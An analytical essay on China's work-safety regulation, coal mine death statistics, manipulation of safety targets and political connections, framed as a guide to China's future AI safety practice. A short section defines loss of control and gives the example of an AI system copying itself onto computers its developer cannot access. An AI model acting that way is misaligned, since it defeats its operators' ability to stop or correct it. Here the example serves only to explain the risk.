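# What China's Record on Industrial and Product Safety Predicts for Its AI Safety Practice

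## How does China regulate dangerous industries?

China uses laws, agencies and career incentives to try to prevent deaths in mines and factories and harm from food, drugs and transport. This system is decades old, so there is a long record of how officials and companies behave when safety costs money or when an accident embarrasses someone. The record on artificial intelligence is far shorter, and analysts disagree about what the older record predicts for it. Some expect the weak local enforcement and cover-ups of coal mining to recur in AI, while others expect AI to resemble civil aviation or nuclear power, where China has done much better.

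### The chain of command

The State Council, China's cabinet, is at the top of the government, followed by the national ministries and then the local governments of provinces, cities, counties and townships. Most ministries have a counterpart department at each level down to the county. Each department takes technical direction from its ministry but belongs to the local government, which pays its staff and largely decides who runs it.

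The main statute is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021). Legislators adopted it in 2002 and amended it in 2009, 2014 and 2021. In November 2026, the Standing Committee's *Decision on Amending Fifteen Laws Including the Emergency Response Law* (2026) changed one paragraph, which now requires governments to include work safety in their general development plans rather than draw up separate safety plans.

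Under the Work Safety Law, companies have primary responsibility for safety, with the top manager the first person responsible, and the government supervises them. The Ministry of Emergency Management oversees work safety nationally, and emergency management departments oversee it in each province, city and county. Other departments, such as those for transport, housing and water, supervise their own industries. If a new industry has no clear regulator, the local government assigns it to the department whose existing work is most similar. Civil aviation, railways, nuclear safety and some other fields have separate laws that take precedence, so the rules described here apply only in part to the sectors that optimists cite.

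China created the Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018. China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* describes the ministry's focus on preventing the worst accidents, those with 30 or more deaths. Mines have a specialised regulator under the ministry, the National Mine Safety Administration, which the Wikipedia article *National Mine Safety Administration* dates to September 2020. Its provincial offices answer to Beijing, so the central government has its own inspectors in the coalfields. The industry still had problems in early 2024, when the State Council issued new coal mine rules. The administration's head, Huang Jinsheng, listed "lax oversight of risks and hidden dangers" among them, according to the central government's website, gov.cn.

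Local governments have reasons to be lenient with the firms they inspect. They share in the taxes that a mine or chemical plant pays, they sometimes own it outright, and their leaders need its jobs and output to meet growth goals. The *Provisions on the Work Safety Responsibility System for Local Party and Government Leaders*, in force since April 2018, make local leaders responsible for both development and safety in their area. When officials protect a firm from safety rules in return for revenue, growth or bribes, it is usually called collusion.

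The division of powers adds to the conflict. A safety department can enter a plant, order workers out and suspend production. The Work Safety Law also lets it have the electricity cut off at a firm that defies its orders, normally with 24 hours' notice, but bars inspections from disrupting normal production. To close a firm permanently, the department must ask the local government, at county level or above, which makes the decision.

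China's central government checks how local governments enforce safety rules. In 2025 the State Council's Work Safety Commission sent 22 task forces across the country to evaluate local performance, as China Daily reported in *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (2026). The Ministry of Emergency Management evidently does not think this has been enough. In October 2026 it promised to fix enforcement that was lenient, lax, soft and hollow, after several major accidents that year exposed the problem. Central inspections now include a special group that looks for officials who let firms go unpunished, according to National Business Daily's *Ministry of Emergency Management: Resolutely Rectify Lax Safety Enforcement* (2026).

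### Targets and the one-vote veto

The Party's personnel system is supposed to counter the pressure on local leaders to put money and growth ahead of safety. Under China's target responsibility system, officials receive numerical targets, including some for safety, and their careers are judged by them. The national emergency management plan for 2026 to 2030 sets 2030 targets of 15% fewer deaths from work accidents and 16% fewer accidents with three or more deaths or comparable damage, according to Xinhua's *Our 15th Five-Year Plan: One Step Closer to Safety in the Next Five Years* (2026).

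Lower levels of government also set their own targets. In Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, the city Party committee and government issued *Implementing Opinions on Advancing Reform and Development in Work Safety* (2018), which set targets for 2015 to 2020. The city aimed to cut accident deaths by 10%, accidents that kill three to nine people by 40%, and deaths per 100 million yuan of economic output by 30%. The last target is easier to meet than it looks, because economic growth also lowers the ratio. If deaths fell by 10%, economic growth of about 29% over the five years would be enough to meet it.

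The 2018 provisions tie leaders' careers to safety. Superiors must consider safety in each leader's annual assessment, and the Party's personnel departments must look at a candidate's safety record before a promotion. The most severe penalty is the one-vote veto, a rule under which failing one priority target, such as safety, cancels an official's other achievements for that year. The 2018 provisions apply the veto to any leader whom superiors hold responsible for an accident, regardless of the yearly figures, and bar that leader from honours and promotion for a set period.

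Leaders who can show that they carried out all their safety duties before the accident are exempt from liability. But in cases of gross neglect with grave consequences, officials remain liable even after transfer, promotion or retirement. Whether this system saves lives or mostly improves the statistics is disputed.

### Why the Party secretary answers too

Each Chinese county has two top leaders: the Party secretary, who is the more senior, and the county head, who runs the government. A 2001 State Council rule made the heads of local governments and their departments punishable for very serious accidents. The 2018 provisions give the Party secretary and the government head joint primary responsibility for safety in their area. Every other member of the leadership is responsible for safety within their own portfolio, so the official in charge of industry, for example, is also in charge of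 industrial safety. The General Offices of the Party and the State Council applied the same principle to food in *Provisions on the Food Safety Responsibility System for Local Party and Government Leaders* (2019).

A recent disaster shows the rule in use. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion in the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi province, killed at least 82 people. By 3 June the authorities were investigating the county's Party chief, Zhao Yongjin, who had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion (Zhang 2026, *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*). A week later they announced that they were also investigating a deputy head of the province's emergency management department (Xinhua 2026, *Emergency official under investigation after fatal north China coal mine explosion*).

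### The four accident grades

An accident's grade determines which level of government handles it. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) define four grades by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss, and an accident only has to reach one of these thresholds to qualify for a grade. English translations of the grade names vary, but "major" normally means at least ten deaths. The fines in the table come from the 2021 Work Safety Law, which raised them well above the 2007 levels.

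| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (million yuan) | Who investigates | Fine on a responsible firm (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1–2 | Under 10 | Under 10 | County government | 0.3–1 |
| Larger | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 to under 50 | City government | 1–2 |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 to under 100 | Provincial government | 2–10 |
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 or more | State Council, or a department it authorises | 10–20 |

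County governments investigate accidents that kill fewer than three people, city governments investigate those that kill three to nine, and deadlier accidents go to a level above the city. A higher government can also take over an inquiry whenever it thinks this necessary.

The Liushenyu explosion fell into the top grade. The State Council set up an investigation team led by the minister of emergency management, with members from the police, the national trade union federation and the energy and mining regulators, according to Beijing News's *State Council Sets Up Investigation Team for the Liushenyu Mine Gas Explosion* (2026). The government of Shanxi province, where the mine is, also took part.

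Inquiries of that kind are rare. China recorded more than 18,000 work accident deaths in 2025, of which 129 occurred in nine major accidents, according to ministry figures reported in China Daily. More than 99% of the deaths therefore occurred in accidents that cities and counties would normally investigate. The State Council's regulations bar anyone with a direct interest in the accident from the investigation team. But the team's members come largely from the local government and its departments, one of which may have licensed the plant or missed the hazard. If nobody was hurt in a general accident, the county may let the firm run the investigation.

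The regulations also have gaps. They exclude pollution accidents and accidents at nuclear facilities or in defence research and production. For an accident that hurts nobody but causes public alarm, an inquiry takes place only if the State Council or a local government considers one necessary.

### One accident, hour by hour

Suppose a pressure vessel bursts at nine in the morning at a private chemical plant in an inland county, killing four workers. Chinese regulations class this as a "larger" accident.

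Workers at the scene must tell the plant's manager at once, and in an emergency they may contact the county authorities directly. The manager has one hour after hearing the news, until about ten o'clock, to notify the county's emergency management department. Because at least three people have died, the manager must also notify the province within that hour, under the separate *Measures for Reporting and Handling Information on Work Safety Accidents*.

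Meanwhile, the county department has two hours to inform the city, and the city then has two hours to inform the province. The province might hear by this route only at two in the afternoon, although the firm should have told it directly by ten. The duplication is meant to make accidents harder to hide, since a county that wanted to conceal one would need the firm to keep quiet as well. Each department must also inform its own government, the police, the trade union and the prosecutors.

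If ten people died, the report would go on to the ministry in Beijing, which would have to inform the State Council immediately. Managers at a state-run coal mine would instead have to make their second call to the provincial office of the National Mine Safety Administration, also within an hour, according to Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety*.

After an accident, local leaders must go straight to the site and organise the rescue, and nobody may destroy evidence. If an injured worker dies within 30 days of the accident, or within seven days for fires and road accidents, the firm has to correct the toll. If the correction moves the accident into a higher grade, a higher level of government can take over the inquiry.

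The city government then appoints its investigators. They have 60 days to deliver a report and can get an extension of up to 60 more. Time spent on technical tests does not count toward these limits. The city has 15 days to respond, and the Work Safety Law calls for prompt publication. Investigations can take much longer in practice. A fireworks factory in Linli county, Hunan province, exploded on 16 June 2025 and killed nine people. An employee had illegally loaded 500 kg of pyrotechnic pellets onto an electric tricycle, which overturned. The provincial government published the investigation report almost sixteen months later, according to Xinhua's *32 public officials punished over deadly fireworks blast in central China's Hunan* (2026). By then 11 people were awaiting trial, and the authorities had held 32 officials accountable for dereliction of duty.

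Punishment for an accident at the imaginary plant could be just as widespread. If the firm was at fault, it pays a fine of one to two million yuan, or two to five times as much in especially grave cases. A manager who neglected safety duties loses 60% of the previous year's income and may also be dismissed or prosecuted. A manager who is dismissed or given a criminal sentence cannot run any firm for five years. After a major or especially major accident, the law bars a responsible manager from running a firm in that industry for life. Inspectors who approved an unsafe plant or ignored a serious hazard risk demotion, dismissal or prosecution. The county's Party secretary and government head face penalties from a formal reprimand to removal from office, in addition to the one-vote veto.

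Hiding the accident is a separate offence. The manager can be fined 60% to 100% of a year's income, and under the 2007 regulations the firm can be fined one to five million yuan. Officials who take part face disciplinary sanctions or prosecution. So a firm at fault can expect a fine if it reports honestly, and a heavier one if it is caught concealing the accident. To make discovery more likely, the Work Safety Law gives everyone the right to report hazards and violations, and requires local governments to reward people whose reports are especially valuable.

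### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating a computer. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and other data. They have to test a model to learn what it can do, because looking at it doesn't reveal everything it can do.

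A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or evading human control. Testers might build a replica of a company's network, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot access. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, is separate from the work safety hierarchy. The four accident grades would also fit such a case badly because they are based on deaths, injuries and direct losses, and there might be none on the day a system escaped its operators' control.

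## Has Chinese industry become safer?

Chinese industry has become safer according to official figures, and coal mining has improved the most. Accidents in Chinese coal mines killed 6,995 people in 2002 and 225 in 2020, although the mines produced more than twice as much coal in 2020. These numbers are suspect because they come from mines and local governments that face punishment for the deaths they report.

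### Coal mining since 2000

The usual measure of coal mine safety is deaths per million tonnes of coal produced, because the death toll can fall just because the industry shrinks. In the 1990s, about 6,000 Chinese miners died each year, or five per million tonnes, according to The Conversation's *Turkey mine disaster: China has shown that safety can be improved rapidly*. The rate was still 5.07 in 2001.

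In 2003, shortly before becoming premier, Wen Jiabao visited miners underground and told local officials that safety was the Party's priority. More than 18,000 miners died over the next three years, as many as in the three years before, according to The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015). The annual toll then fell quickly, to 931 in 2014.

Deaths in China's coal mines fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 931 in 2014. China mined 3.9 billion tonnes of coal in 2014, so the death rate that year was 0.24 per million tonnes. The Economist put the improvement since 2002 at twenty-fold, which implies a 2002 rate of about 4.8 and an output of about 1.5 billion tonnes. Output therefore grew about 2.7 times over the period. At the 2002 rate, about 18,700 people would have died mining the coal produced in 2014.

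| Year | Deaths in coal mines | Output (billion tonnes) | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6,995 | about 1.5 | about 4.8 |
| 2012 | about 1,370 | 3.66 | 0.374 |
| 2014 | 931 | 3.9 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 375 | about 3.5 | 0.106 |
| 2020 | 225 | 3.84 | about 0.059 |
| 2021 | about 180 | 4.1 | 0.044 |
| 2023 | about 440 | 4.66 | 0.094 |
| 2025 | about 210, if output matched 2023 | – | 0.045 |

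Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others. The rate for 2001, the deaths for 2002 and the figures for 2017 come from *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures for coal mine accidents*. The 2012 rate comes from Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting*, and the 2012 output comes from an article on China Labour Bulletin's website. China Labour Bulletin also gives the official deaths for 2020, and *Multi-dimensional safety risk assessment on coal mines under the profitability dilemma* gives that year's output. China Daily reported the 2021 figures, and the 2023 output comes from Xinhua's *China's coal output up 1.9 pct in December* (2024). The last two rates come from annual reports by the National Bureau of Statistics of China, its *Statistical Communiqué* on 2023 and its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's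 Republic of China on the 2025 National Economic and Social Development*.

Almost all of the improvement came before 2021. The death rate more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to roughly its 2021 level by 2025. A single accident can now substantially raise the death toll for a whole year. The Liushenyu explosion of May 2026 killed at least 82 people, about two fifths of the estimated toll for all of 2025.

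Coal mining has also improved more than other mining. China Daily reported that 503 people died in Chinese mines in 2021. About 180 of them died in coal mines, so metal mines, quarries and other non-coal mines accounted for nearly two thirds of the deaths. In 2025 the death rate in coal mining fell by 23.7%, while deaths across all mining fell by 6.1%, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025).

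### All workplaces

In 2015 China had 66,000 workplace deaths and 282,000 accidents, according to a report to the national legislature covered in AFP's *66,000 workplace deaths in China last year* (2016). Deaths had halved since 2002, which implies a 2002 toll of about 132,000, and accidents had fallen from one million.

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué* on 2016 gives a total of 43,062 deaths, about a third fewer than in 2015. But Shine's *Workplace accidents continue to decline* reported that the head of the work safety administration had announced a fall of only 4.1%. The figures differ because the administration stopped counting "non-production accidents" in 2016, according to a footnote in the communiqué that does not define the term. If deaths really fell by 4.1%, the 2015 total under the new definition was about 45,000, so the change removed about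 21,000 deaths a year from the statistics.

The Ministry of Emergency Management counted more than 19,800 accidents in 2025, down 8.7%, according to China Daily. The National Bureau of Statistics puts the year's death toll at 18,261, down 7%.

Comparing 2025 directly with 2002 shows an 86% fall in deaths, but part of that comes from the new definition. It is fairer to combine the changes measured within each definition. Deaths fell by half from 2002 to 2015, by 4% in 2016 and by 58% from 2016 to 2025. Together these make a fall of about 80%, so the change of definition accounts for only a small part of the recorded improvement.

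The risk to an individual worker has fallen more slowly than total deaths. In industrial, mining and commercial companies, accidents killed 1.702 of every 100,000 employees in 2016 and 1.040 in 2025, a fall of 39%. So some of the larger fall in total deaths must have come from outside these companies, or from these companies employing fewer people.

### How China compares with other countries

In the 1990s, Indian coal mines had about 0.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal, a tenth of China's rate then, according to The Conversation. China's rate was below that level by 2012, and in 2025 it was less than a tenth of India's 1990s rate. Because the Indian figure is decades old, it doesn't show which country's mines are safer now.

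Comparisons with the United States depend heavily on the measure. In 2010 China lost about fifteen times as many coal miners per tonne as the United States, but only about 1.15 times as many per hour worked. The ratios differ because an American miner produced about fourteen times as much coal as a Chinese miner. 2010 was also an unusually bad year in the United States, where one explosion in West Virginia killed 29 miners.

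*Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the US mine safety regulator (MSHA), gives some idea of how fast mining can become safer. It lists 478 deaths among 254,725 American coal miners in 1957, or 188 per 100,000, and 8 deaths among 62,246 miners in 2025, or 13 per 100,000. The risk to each miner thus fell about fifteen-fold in 68 years. China's deaths per tonne of coal fell about a hundredfold in 23 years, but that rate also falls when each miner produces more coal. If new machines let a miner dig ten times as much coal in an equally dangerous shift, deaths per tonne fall by 90% but the miner is no safer. The risk to each Chinese miner must therefore have fallen by much less than a hundredfold.

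China's geology puts it at a disadvantage in these comparisons. According to *Variance Analysis in China's Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining*, about 81% of the country's coal capacity is underground, while surface mines are widespread elsewhere. Surface mines have no roof to collapse on workers, gas rarely builds up in them, and they need fewer workers per tonne of coal.

China's official death rate for industry as a whole is lower than the American rate, but the two are not directly comparable. The American rate in 2016 was 3.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2016* (2017), more than twice China's 1.702. The American census covers nearly all kinds of work, including farming and trucking, while the Chinese rate covers only industrial, mining and commercial companies. Dividing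 all 43,062 Chinese deaths by a workforce of more than 750 million gives between five and six per 100,000, higher than the American rate. That figure still leaves out the "non-production accidents".

### Why did coal mining become safer?

China had 34,000 coal mines in 2000 and 5,700 in 2018, while total capacity almost tripled from its 1999 level, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *China's coal mines report steady safety improvement*. By 2020 there were 4,495 mines, which produced an average of about 850,000 tonnes each that year, roughly twenty times as much as in the early 2000s.

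The mines that closed were mostly small and dangerous. Small local mines relied on blasting and simple machinery and had weaker technology and management than the large state-owned mines, according to *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths in Coal Mining*. Closing them lowers the national death rate even if the remaining mines get no safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small mines produce half the coal at 8 deaths per million tonnes and large mines produce the other half at 1.6. The national rate is then 4.8, and it drops to 1.6 if all production moves to the large mines. Reaching 0.045 would still require the large mines to become much safer.

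Consolidation and mechanisation helped make Chinese coal mines safer. The government merged many small and medium-sized mines into bigger companies, which could better afford ventilation, gas drainage and modern equipment. Machines that cut the coal and hold up the roof also keep people away from the most dangerous places. In August 2026 the government announced a plan to extend this mechanisation by putting robots into hazardous jobs, starting with disaster-prone mines and those that have had major accidents. Tunnelling, roof support and blasting are among the likely priorities, according to *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang Weilan, 2026).

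Regulation became stricter over the same period. China set up a vertical system of coal mine inspection in 1999. Between 2012 and about 2018, inspectors carried out 139,000 inspections and halted production at 3,360 operations, according to Hellenic Shipping News. The number of major accidents fell from 76 in 1999 to two in 2018. China Labour Bulletin noted that gas explosions caused about a third of coal mine deaths between 2002 and 2019, and that officials treated the absence of a major one in 2020 as a sign of progress.

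The economy changed too. As better jobs appeared elsewhere, fewer people had to work in the most dangerous mines, and profitable companies had more money to spend on safety. Tim Wright, a historian of the Chinese coal industry, gives these economic changes an important role in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021), but concludes that state commitment and policy were central to at least the speed and size of the improvement.

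It is hard to be more exact than that because most of these changes happened nationwide at about the same time, and some are the same policy under different names. When a county closes a small mine and a state company takes over its coal, that is stricter regulation, consolidation and usually mechanisation. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents and the safety policies in the Chinese coal mining industry from 2008 to 2021* relates 2,563 accidents to safety policies, but a correlation over time cannot separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of whatever else changed that year.

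*Race to Safety*, by Shi and Xi, better isolates the role of officials. Using quarterly data on Chinese cities, it found that coal mine deaths in a city rose and fell with those in other cities whose leaders answer to the same superiors. The effect stopped at provincial borders, which coal seams and coal prices cross, so geology or the market is unlikely to explain it. Shi and Xi attribute the pattern to the way superiors evaluate local leaders, which tends to make the leaders' safety efforts rise and fall together. More data seem necessary to rule out two other explanations. A province-wide inspection drive could produce the same pattern, and so could officials who adjust the deaths they report to stay under the yearly death ceilings their superiors set.

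The setback after 2021 suggests that safety still competes with demand for coal. In 2021 regulators allowed 207 mines to raise production, which added 110 million tonnes, according to China Daily. National output rose by about 14% over the next two years, while the death rate more than doubled. Part of the rise in the death rate may come from better counting, however, because officials later corrected the 2022 accident data.

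### Can the figures be trusted?

That correction is one reason to distrust the first figures published for any year. In January 2023 the ministry announced that workplace deaths had fallen 23.6% in 2022 (Xinhua, *China sees improving workplace safety performances in 2022*, 2023). A year later, the National Bureau of Statistics of China disclosed in a footnote to its communiqué that the 2022 data had been "verified and adjusted". The corrected data imply a coal death rate of about 0.076 for 2022, 73% higher than in 2021.

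Something similar may have happened in 2025. Jiang (2025), in *China records a big drop in workplace accidents and deaths*, reports 12,804 deaths in the first nine months, down 16.2% from a year earlier. Over the full year, deaths fell only 7%. If both figures are right, deaths in the last three months were about a quarter higher than in the same months of 2024. A run of accidents that autumn could explain the rise, but so could late reporting by local governments or a revision of the 2024 figures.

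The accident count is even less useful than the death count. China recorded about four accidents for every death in 2015 and about one in 2025. Workplaces have many injuries for every death, so the current figure must leave out most accidents that only injure people. The fall from one million accidents to fewer than 20,000 is therefore mostly due to changes in counting.

The coal series counts sudden deaths and leaves out all deaths from occupational disease. Black lung, or pneumoconiosis, is a scarring of the lungs from breathing coal or rock dust for years, and it can kill a miner long after retirement. Mechanisation may even make it worse, because cutting machines raise a lot of dust unless water sprays and ventilation control it. Miners' health may therefore have improved much less than the fall in sudden deaths implies.

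Outsiders can only partly check the death count. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group, kept its own map of work accidents and found that the official coal figures for 2020 roughly matched it. This is some evidence that the ministry does not simply invent its totals. But a map of known accidents cannot include one that a mine hid successfully. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents* explains that the mine safety regulator publishes details only of accidents that kill three or more people. Accidents with one or two deaths appear only in the yearly totals, and they are the easiest to hide.

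Wright also doubts some of the yearly figures. When officials reported that the coal death rate had improved by more than 30% in 2012, he told Radio Free Asia, in the article on China Labour Bulletin's website, that this was hard to believe. But he finds it "almost impossible" that the official data would show a remarkable improvement since 2003 if there hadn't been one.

Arithmetic supports him. At the 2002 death rate, mining the 4.66 billion tonnes of coal that China produced in 2023 would have killed about 22,000 people. The official rate implies about 440 deaths. If mining were still as dangerous as it was in 2002, mines would have to be hiding 98% of their deaths, even though the industry now has far fewer and larger mines, which are easier to monitor. If they hid half, the true rate would still have fallen by about 96% since 2002. Mines surely hid some deaths in 2002 as well, which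 would make the real improvement larger.

The fall in total workplace deaths is less certain, because most of these deaths happen in small accidents that nobody outside the government can check. But even if officials missed a third of the deaths in 2025 and none in 2002, the toll would still have fallen by about 70%. The yearly changes are much less reliable, because late reports or a later correction could erase a fall as small as the 7% announced for 2025.

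## What happens when officials are given safety targets?

Safety targets have changed both how Chinese officials act and what they report. In 2004 the central government began giving provinces yearly maximums for accident deaths, known as death ceilings. Economists have since found evidence that tying promotion to safety can prevent deaths, but also signs that officials manipulated the death counts and that enforcement stayed weak where the targets did not apply.

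### How the ceilings worked

Before 2004, provincial officials rose mainly by delivering economic growth. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) reports that under the new system of safety targets, the central government assigned each province accident ceilings, which the province divided among its cities. Different categories of accident had their own ceilings, and a province that exceeded one put its officials' promotions at risk.

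An official who decides whether to inspect a particular mine may not worry about a provincial ceiling. Many provinces therefore added "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials depend on meeting the target the province had set for their area. The first province adopted such a rule in 2005, but 11 of the 31 provincial governments still had none in mid-2014. Some had weaker versions, such as Qinghai's 2005 rules on monitoring work safety, which set no punishment for officials who missed their quotas.

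The threat to promotion matters because safety was otherwise a small part of an official's evaluation. In one city in Guangdong province, social order and workplace safety together made up 10% of local leaders' scores in 2009, according to research that Shi and Xi cite. A leader could make up for points lost on safety with points gained on growth. The one-vote veto removes that option by blocking promotion after a missed safety target.

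### Too few provinces just above the ceiling

If officials adjust their figures to meet a ceiling, many provinces should report slightly fewer deaths than the ceiling allows, and very few should report slightly more. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found such a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accidental death. According to Liu's *Online Appendix "Where Are the Missing Dead?"* (2023), Fisman and Wang collected quarterly provincial figures for 2005 to 2012 by hand from the *People's Daily* and added unpublished data from the work safety administration.

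A hypothetical example shows why the break is suspicious. In it, provinces file 1,000 annual reports, and each province has a ceiling of 100 deaths a year. Deaths occur independently, and a province that makes no special effort averages 100 a year. The table shows how many reports would fall close to the ceiling in three situations.

| Situation | 97–98 deaths | 99–100 deaths | 101–102 deaths | 103–104 deaths |
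|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, no extra safety effort | 78 | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Honest reports, safety effort cuts the average to 90 | 60 | 49 | 39 | 30 |
| No extra effort, but four in five provinces with 101–104 deaths report 99 or 100 | 78 | 201 | 16 | 15 |

Real safety effort makes high death totals rarer, but the decline is gradual. A governor can make mines safer but can't control whether 99 or 102 people die, because the last few deaths depend on chance. Someone falsifying a report can pick the exact number, so false reports cluster just under the ceiling.

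Provinces could produce part of this pattern without cheating. A province that reaches 97 deaths in November could shut its mines until January and finish the year under the ceiling. Shi and Xi note that the signs of manipulation in the ceilings data appear only when the fourth quarter is included, which fits both closures and cheating at the end of the year. But a single accident can take the count from 97 to 103, and closing mines can't bring a province back under a ceiling it has already passed. Closing mines also does little to prevent road deaths.

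Other data could distinguish between the two explanations. If a province closed its mines, coal output and injuries should fall along with deaths. If it only delayed its reports, output should hold steady and reported deaths should be unusually high in January. Hospital records or insurance claims would also help, if the officials who report the deaths do not control those records. Fisman and Wang say only that the break is suggestive of manipulation.

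The same study found that reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But these incentives also give city officials more reason to hide deaths, so the actual difference between provinces may be smaller than the reported one.

### Which deaths went missing?

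In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Liu (2023) looked for manipulated accident figures by comparing accidents that are easy to observe with accidents that are not. Officials compete for promotion, so each has a reason to notice when a rival's figures look false. They can do this for road crashes, which happen in public, but accidents inside a mine or factory can be hidden.

Liu compared changes in provinces affected by the new death cap with changes in a control group, using 13,350 fatal accidents recorded between July 2000 and December 2005. The cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. All of the decline was in accidents other than road traffic accidents, where deaths fell by about 42% and accidents by about 41%. Road deaths did not clearly change.

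Liu concludes that officials reported honestly where their peers could check them and misreported elsewhere. But real safety work could produce the same result, because an inspector can close a dangerous mine far more easily than they can stop a tired driver. The road estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the same 42% fall.

The data also have large gaps. They include about 43,000 deaths over five and a half years, while the official toll for 2002 alone was well over 100,000. When Liu divided the data by month instead of year, the overall effect on deaths almost disappeared, perhaps because many months had no records.

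An accident that kills three people usually attracts more scrutiny than one that kills two, so a county might report two deaths when there were three. If this had become common under the cap, reported accidents with two deaths should have increased. Liu found that accidents with exactly three deaths fell by about 44%, and that those with two probably fell as well. Officials therefore seem to have prevented accidents or left them entirely unreported, more than they understated the number of deaths.

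### Competition between cities

The best evidence that promotion incentives changed behaviour in coal mining is Shi and Xi's finding that deaths in a province's coal cities rise and fall together. They studied 163 cities from 2001 to 2011, which together produced more than 97% of China's coal in 2010. When average deaths in the province's other coal cities were 10% higher, a city's own deaths in the same quarter were roughly 4% higher. Among cities within 300 km of each other, the link was less than a tenth as strong across a provincial border as within a province.

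A city that does nothing while others reduce their deaths looks worse to the province's leaders. In 2010 the head of work safety in Sichuan province described an "unfolding competition on workplace safety" after Shanxi closed small mines much faster. Sichuan then set safety targets and technical standards for all its cities.

The pattern was stronger when superiors cared more about safety. In 2005 the central government made the work safety administration a full ministry and introduced tougher penalties for officials after accidents. After that, a city's response to its neighbours' deaths in the previous quarter was almost three times as strong. The response was also stronger between cities of similar wealth, whose leaders are more likely to compete for the same jobs. It grew as the Party's five-yearly national congress approached, although the evidence for that is statistically weaker.

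Shi and Xi ran further tests that make two alternative explanations, province-wide inspection drives and false reporting, look less likely. They controlled for everything that affected a whole province in a particular quarter, which should remove the effect of an inspection drive. The link between cities in the same quarter barely changed. The link to neighbours' deaths in the previous quarter became too imprecise to interpret, but it remained when they counted only neighbours within 250 km.

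To test for false reporting, the researchers dropped the fourth quarter of every year, when officials have most reason to adjust their totals, and got nearly the same result. They also expected more cheating in cities far from the provincial capital, which superiors find harder to supervise, but those cities showed no stronger pattern. Neither test would detect officials who hide deaths steadily throughout the year, so competition to report fewer deaths could produce much the same pattern as competition to improve safety.

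Even if everyone reports honestly, competition of this kind only pushes a city to keep up with its neighbours, so a city whose neighbours are all unsafe is under little pressure to improve.

Political meetings offer another test, because an accident is especially embarrassing when a province's leaders are in the news. Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013), whose work Shi and Xi summarise, found that coal mining death rates fell significantly before the provincial "two sessions", the annual meetings of the legislature and the political advisory body. If the fall was real, officials could make mines safer at short notice and chose not to for the rest of the year. Delayed reports could also explain the fall, as could the Lunar New Year if researchers don't adjust carefully for it, because the holiday is close to many of these meetings and empties many mines.

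### Firms with friends in government

Safety targets depend on officials' willingness to enforce rules against local firms, which collusion weakens. A mine or chemical plant needs dozens of official approvals to operate, and a well-connected firm may get them without the required safeguards. Some firms give local officials shares, so the officials gain from higher profits. Inspectors may also avoid a firm whose managers outrank them.

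Fisman and Wang (2015) measured how much political connections matter for worker safety. They examined every publicly traded Chinese company in mining, oil and gas, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. Their data covered 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in its home city, or an official of at least equal rank in the provincial or central government. More than 90% of these executives came from city government.

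| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 employees a year, all companies | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |
| Chance of a pollution fine in a year | 7.1% | 17% |

The last three rows cover only companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. Connected companies are larger and more often state-owned, so the raw death rates exaggerate the effect of connections. After adjusting for size, profits, state ownership, industry and province, Fisman and Wang estimate that the death rate at connected companies was about three times the rate at unconnected ones. Among companies whose status changed, the rate was a little more than twice as high when they had a connected executive as when they did not.

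The figures on violations suggest that connections protect a firm from inspectors until it has a fatal accident. Connected companies then lost more than 8% of their market value within 30 trading days, relative to unconnected ones, and became less likely to keep a connected executive. But connected executives had little personal reason to spend more on safety, since 19 of the 26 who left in the year after a fatal accident took senior jobs at other companies.

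The executives were not randomly assigned to companies, so the study can't prove that their connections caused the deaths. A company might hire a former vice-mayor because it is about to start a dangerous project and expects trouble. Fisman and Wang reply that such a company should suffer less than others after an accident, but connected companies suffered more. Poor management could also explain the deaths, but connected companies were more profitable.

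The evidence on inspections is weaker than the evidence on deaths. It comes from newspaper reports, and a well-connected company may be able to keep its violations out of the papers. Chance alone would also produce a gap as large as the one between 0% and 4.6% about one time in nine.

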